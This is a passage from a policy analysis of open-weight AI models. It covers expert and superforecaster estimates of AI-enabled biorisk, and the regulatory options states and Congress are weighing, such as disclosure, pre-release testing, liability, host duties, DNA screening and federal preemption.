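Because incident records are sparse, some researchers have asked experts to estimate the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. More than three-quarters of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

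The participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached certain abilities and that governments and companies had introduced certain safeguards. The table gives the experts' median answers. The superforecasters' answers about AI's abilities were similar.

| Assumption | Estimated risk in 2028 |
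|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards in the last row, frontier models would have to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together the measures removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the risk.

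This gives only limited support for keeping the most capable models closed, because the 0.4% figure is for the whole package, and DNA screening or protection against jailbreaks may account for much of the reduction. The package also assumes action by several large economies, so a single state that required closed weights would have a much smaller effect.

### How far to trust the estimates

The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists by April 2025. Most of the experts had expected no model to do so until after 2030.

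A later survey suggests that the experts' estimate of the risk has not risen to 1.5%, even though AI has met the condition. After o3 had matched the virologists, but before the Active Site trial reported its results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question about 2028. The median answer was again 0.3%, although the new question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

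Some respondents may not have known about o3's result. Another possible reason is that a conditional forecast does not isolate cause and effect. Respondents told in early 2025 to assume that AI would soon match top virologists might have inferred that AI was advancing faster in every way, and raised their estimates for that reason. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would then reflect much more than the effect of that one ability.

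The forecasts also varied widely around the medians. In the later survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. Subject expertise did not obviously improve accuracy. The virologists made the least accurate predictions of the Active Site results, expecting 40% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks when about 5% did. The superforecasters' median was 16%, about three times too high. These groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain.

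Nobody can check the risk estimates against experience in any reasonable time. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year and about 86% if it is 1.5%, so a decade without one would do little to show which figure was right.

The estimates are still useful for deciding how seriously to take the problem. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% in the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Even someone who thinks the experts overstate the increase tenfold would have reason to pay for cheap precautions. But the estimates are too uncertain to justify a precise limit on what a model may do, and they do not isolate the risk from open-weight models.

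Of the 65 people who answered a second time after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Respondents also made forecasts about experiments, which are easier to check. They expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a future trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%.

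## Policy choices open to state legislators

State legislators must decide how to handle open-weight models before better trials and forecasts are available. California's new session opened on 7 December 2026 with more than a dozen AI bills, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). Meanwhile, members of Congress are working on measures that could override state laws. Most of the options can be combined. For example, a state could require the same disclosures from every large developer and require DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

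### Equal disclosure duties

California, New York and Illinois already require the same disclosures from a large developer whether or not it publishes its model weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and finds the same core elements in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts.

A state could make these disclosures more useful by asking for facts that matter mainly for open weights, such as how capable the model is once someone has removed its safeguards and how much retraining would undo any filtering of the training data. Casper and colleagues found that developers of open models rarely report such tests, so the rule would produce new information. Developers can supply this information before release, whereas they can report misuse of private copies only if they hear of it.

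The main objection is that disclosure doesn't stop a company from publishing a dangerous model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made this case in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. If a company finds that a model it has already deployed poses a substantial catastrophic risk, SB 53 does not require it to reduce the risk. A company could also write a framework that commits it to almost nothing. ARI quotes *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the working group that Newsom commissioned. That report used the history of tobacco to argue that transparency needs independent verification.

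Illinois has since added audits, which address part of this criticism. But an auditor there checks whether a company obeyed the law and kept its promises, so a company with weak promises can pass. The best reply is that disclosure places little burden on companies and gives legislators evidence they lack, especially on biology and chemistry.

### An exemption for open models

Legislators could exempt developers of open models from some or all of the duties that apply to developers of closed ones. The sponsors of a House discussion draft support a limited version of this exemption. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), the draft would override California's AB 2013, which makes developers of every size post summaries of their training data. It would instead concentrate reporting on frontier developers and exempt open-source developers and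 start-ups. The wording doesn't make clear whether a large company that published a frontier model's weights would be exempt.

The technology industry made a broader case for openness in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July. Its first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Microsoft coordinated the letter, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and 235 companies had signed it by 2 August.

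The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control at release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose a prohibition and warn that "premature restrictions" would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They want protections tied to demonstrated harms. They also ask for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, and for public investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools.

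Many of the signatories would profit from more open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Meta, Mistral and Reflection publish open-weight models, Hugging Face hosts them, and companies such as Replit build products on other developers' models and gain when those get cheaper. Google and OpenAI signed within days, although they mostly sell access to closed models. Anthropic, which also mostly sells access to closed models, had not signed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update published weights. Cheap open models could also reduce Anthropic's profits, so there are financial interests on both sides.

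The break-in at Hugging Face supports the letter's claim about defenders. The letter's demand for demonstrated harms is harder to justify, because the harm might come from a model that nobody can withdraw. Most of its arguments are against banning open weights, which no enacted state law does, and they are much weaker against a duty to test a model before release. Microsoft itself has since called for legal limits on the most dangerous AI capabilities and for government evaluation of advanced models, in a white paper described in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

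### Knowledge, control and the age-assurance law

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, defends open development without asking for a blanket exemption. He argues that the duties of a person or company should match what they know and control, and that lawmakers too often assume one company makes a product, distributes it and governs its use. Developers of open software usually cannot monitor what others do with it.

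His main example is California's Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025. The act requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date during account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this because they run the account systems for iOS and Windows. But volunteers maintain many versions of the free operating system Linux, some of which have no central accounts. The act also seemed to make people responsible even if they had only contributed code to an operating system or app. Open-source groups warned that small projects might have to stop serving users in the state.

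Legislators responded with a revising bill, AB 1856. It limits the duties to stand-alone consumer apps and operating systems, leaving out the components used to build them. It also excludes from the term "operating system provider" anyone who distributes the software under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach.

Part of this reasoning also applies to AI models. The publisher of an open-weight model could not comply with a duty to monitor every user or shut down every copy, just as a group of Linux volunteers cannot run an account system. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 1047 had already applied this reasoning to the bill's shutdown duty, which covered only models under the developer's control.

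Other parts of the age law carry over poorly to AI models. The law still works reasonably well with Linux exempt, because most children use devices from large companies that have to comply. But someone seeking help with a weapon would look for an exempt model, and would need only one capable one. A missing age signal also does much less harm than the harms the frontier laws address.

The developers also differ, because some models are made by companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on them rather than by groups of volunteers. Before release, such a company has nearly complete control over its model. It chooses the training data, can test altered versions, and decides whether to publish. By Slater's own principle, it should have duties at that stage. The principle supports exempting the company from monitoring private copies, but not from testing the model before release.

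An exemption based on the licence could also let a developer avoid its duties by giving users more freedom. If two developers published equally dangerous models, one under a permissive licence and one under a restrictive licence, only the first would clearly escape the law. As Slater explains, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act instead largely excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity and gives certain organisations that support open-source software lighter duties. A state could take a similar approach to protect university laboratories and hobbyists without exempting a large company.

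Slater adds that open-source developers won these changes because they had people with the technical and legal expertise to negotiate with legislators, which small projects often lack.

### Testing and conditions before release

One argument for setting conditions on release is that nobody can recall published weights. Another is that a company gains customers, reputation or investment by publishing, while other people would bear most of the harm from a mistake. Z.AI, which publishes open models itself, co-wrote the framework that calls for treating them more strictly than equally capable closed models.

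ARI's criticism of SB 53 concerns frontier models in general, but it applies more strongly to models that a company cannot withdraw. ARI wants minimum standards, emergency powers, and a ban on releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act contained such a ban when ARI cited it as an example, but the state's legislators later removed the ban.

A state could choose among several conditions:

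- The developer must test versions of the model without safeguards, and let an outside evaluator check the results.
- The developer must first offer the model through its own service for a set period, so that defenders can use it to find and fix flaws.
- The developer may not publish the weights if altered versions exceed a stated level of danger.

The first two requirements would delay a release but not necessarily prevent it. Developers can meet them, since OpenAI tested altered versions of gpt-oss and Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3.

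The main new proposal is California's AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December. According to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally or releasing them. The state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers. Companies would have 24 hours to report a critical incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The California Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders. Newsweek reports that these could include orders to suspend a model's training, use or release.

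Such an order could stop a release, but it would not stop people from running copies they had downloaded once the weights were public. The provision for embedded evaluators may therefore be more useful, because they could see test results while the state still had time to act. The office's summary includes no separate provision for open weights.

AB 1 would also cover more companies. *RTFB*, a blogger's commentary on the bill (Mowshowitz, 2026), puts its computing threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current one. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, regardless of revenue. An independent laboratory with $200 million in revenue and a large research budget is exempt from the main duties under the enacted laws, but would be subject to all of the duties under AB 1.

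California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Secure AI Project, sponsor AB 1. They also sponsor SB 27, which is mainly about AI systems that improve themselves and would let the state limit the computing power that companies devote to frontier research. Mowshowitz endorses both bills, though he expects legislators to fix technical problems in AB 1. He also mentions SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium.

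Opponents can fairly object that researchers don't know how capable a model must be before a state should block it. A limit set at answers as good as an expert's would block almost every leading open model, although the best laboratory trial was inconclusive on whether AI helped novices. A higher limit would be partly a guess. If an equivalent Chinese model is already online, blocking an American one would also reduce privacy, research and competition while adding little safety.

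Supporters can reply that testing and staged access do not depend on an exact limit. They can also point to cybersecurity, where government agencies have measured open models attacking simulated networks with little human help. A legislature acting on that evidence would have to write its own definition of the danger, because the enacted laws do not cover models that help a human hacker. A waiting period gives defenders extra time only if nobody else publishes a comparable model first, so it is most useful for a model clearly ahead of other open ones.

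CSIS notes that the modest state laws passed while the most demanding versions failed. That may be changing. Focal News reports that Newsom and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, both back new rules.

### Liability for harm caused by others

A legislature could make a developer pay when someone uses its model, or a modified copy, to cause mass harm. A strict rule would apply whatever precautions the developer had taken, while a milder one would apply only if the developer had failed to take reasonable care before release. Senate negotiators have considered something like the milder rule. According to Stan, their draft would create a duty of care requiring companies to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

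Liability appeals to people who doubt that officials can choose the right tests. The developer knows its model best, and the threat of damages gives it a reason to look for dangers that no statute lists.

Many open developers strongly oppose liability for damage caused with their models. *California Reframes AI Regulations*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls SB 1047 "deeply flawed" and counts such liability among its counterproductive requirements. An open-weight developer would risk liability for strangers' actions for as long as copies of the model existed, and a university or start-up might not be able to afford insurance. A reasonable-care rule, like the one in SB 1047, meets much of this objection because it would not punish a careful developer.

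Liability may deter less than its supporters hope. Victims would struggle to prove that a model made a difference to an attack or, if the attacker ran it privately, which model it was. Liability also deters less when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. A $1 billion judgment would already ruin a company worth $200 million, so the threat of a $10 billion one gives it no further reason to prevent the larger disaster.

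Slater's principle suggests a narrower rule for people who remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. They know what they have changed, and the enacted laws don't cover them. The rule would need to exempt researchers, as well as security staff who use such models because ordinary ones refuse legitimate work. It would do little about anonymous uploads.

### Duties on hosts and deployers

States could also regulate the companies that store models, rent out computing power or build services on other people's models. A state could require a hosting site to remove copies advertised for harmful use, or a cloud provider to identify customers who run the largest models. It could require testing and filters from businesses that offer an open model to the public.

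*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, recommends aiming testing standards mainly at cloud providers, coding platforms and software vendors. These companies often leave testing to others. Microsoft, for example, tells customers in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". The article's proposals are for the federal government, but states could place similar duties on companies doing business with their residents.

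Companies that host open models can also have contracts with foreign developers. Under Kimi K3's licence, any company that sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Customers might never see the terms, but a state could require the host to disclose the parts that affect safety.

This approach fits Slater's principle well, since a host controls its own servers and a deployer knows what its service is for. The main objection is that it misses capable attackers, who can run their own copies of a model. Checks on cloud customers would also reduce privacy, and compliance costs could favor large hosts over small ones.

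The evidence suggests a modest benefit, mostly against casual users and for the largest models. Hosting sites already struggle to find every copy that breaks their rules, so requiring them to act on a copy once someone reports it would be more realistic than requiring them to inspect every upload.

### Controls on physical materials

A state could require every company that ships synthetic DNA there to screen the order and the customer, and bar laboratories in the state from buying from companies that don't. It could similarly tighten rules on chemicals used in weapons. An attacker would still need the materials, whichever AI model they consulted.

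Screening DNA orders should appeal to both sides of the debate over open weights because it doesn't restrict anyone's software. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected safeguards on models and DNA orders together to remove most of the added risk, but they did not estimate the effect of screening alone.

The main objection to a state screening law, apart from the burden on suppliers and laboratories, is that an attacker could have the DNA delivered to a neighbouring state. One state's law would therefore leave a large gap until others followed. A big state might still change national practice, because a supplier that has to screen orders for Californian customers may find it simpler to screen every order.

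Nothing comparable exists for cyberattacks, which don't require anything to be shipped. But a state can protect its own networks and help hospitals, schools and local governments protect theirs. This help would need to go beyond basic protection, which did not always stop Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's simulations.

### What one state can enforce

Most of these options would be hard to enforce because many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies with few or no assets in the US, and a file published anywhere can reach any state within hours. Just Security's article notes that even a national ban could not recall weights that people have already downloaded, and that the July industry letter never mentions China.

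| Option | Who would have to comply | Effect on a Chinese model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| Equal disclosure | Developers | Applies on paper but is hard to enforce |
| Exemption for open models | Nobody | None |
| Conditions on release | Developers | Could not stop publication abroad |
| Liability | Developers, and perhaps people who alter models | Victims would struggle to collect damages abroad |
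| Duties on hosts and deployers | Companies doing business in the state | Covers the copies these companies host or use |
| Controls on materials | Suppliers and buyers | Works whichever model the attacker used |

A state can enforce its law most easily against companies that have offices, assets or paying customers there, including most American developers and the large hosting and cloud companies. It can also prosecute residents who use a model to commit a crime, decide which models its own agencies buy, and require suppliers to show test results. According to Just Security's article, voluntary federal guidelines can become binding when agencies write them into contracts, as happened with a standard for protecting sensitive information held by defence contractors. A state could do the same with a testing standard.

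Strict duties on developers could therefore fall mainly on American companies, whose best open model, by Raschka's estimate, is already about three months behind the best Chinese one. That is a serious drawback if American open models have better safeguards or if their makers are easier to hold to account. There is still reason to keep some duties, because an American developer could be the first to release a model with a dangerous ability, and a duty would give the state a chance to act.

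### Leaving the matter to Congress

The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under its framework, states would keep general laws on fraud and child protection and would still control their own use of AI. A single national rule would also spare developers from following many different state rules.

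The federal government has tools that states lack. It can control chip exports and impose sanctions on foreign developers. The Commerce Department could also bar American firms from hosting particular Chinese models, under powers it has already used against Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. If the main danger comes from foreign models, these tools reach further than any state law could.

Whether Congress will act is another matter. The table gives the latest reported position of the main pending measures.

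| Measure | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 1 | Risk assessment before release, state-assigned evaluators, emergency orders | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
| California SB 27 | Reports on the use of computing power, with limits on frontier research | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (House) | National framework; overrides state laws on model development for three years | Discussion draft from June 2026, not formally introduced |
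| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (House) | Published safety frameworks and independent evaluation | Introduced 23 July 2026, in committee |
| Senate draft | Duty of care, power to block releases, override of state laws | No text published by mid-September 2026; talks stalled later that month |

California's legislators will begin work in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Neither AB 1 nor SB 27 is law, and both could change a great deal, as SB 1047 and SB 53 did.

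The House discussion draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but Roll Call reports that it would spare laws on their use and deployment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would probably displace conditions on release too. Duties on companies that deploy models would be more likely to survive, and controls on DNA orders more likely still, because those controls don't regulate AI. Three years is also a long time in this field, between five and twelve times the recent estimates of how far open models trail closed ones.

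The draft's sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, have formally introduced one part of it as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would give federal officials 180 days to write minimum requirements, which no state law has, for developers' safety frameworks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). It is still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins on 3 January, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

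Groups that want strong federal rules have mixed views on these proposals. ARI published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the wider draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but opposed passing it as written. LawAI wants Congress to override fewer state laws and give federal agencies somewhat stronger powers.

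The Senate draft goes further. Stan reports that it would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. For open weights, this could work like the ban that New York dropped, but nationwide. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

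Democrats won that election and will control both chambers from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the result could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Earlier attempts to block state AI laws have had little success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on them (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

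Developers may release several generations of open models while a state waits for Congress to act, but if the state passes its own law, Congress may override it soon after companies have paid to comply. Legislators can limit that wasted spending by writing the law to stop applying once an equivalent federal standard takes effect, and by starting with the duties that Congress seems least likely to override.
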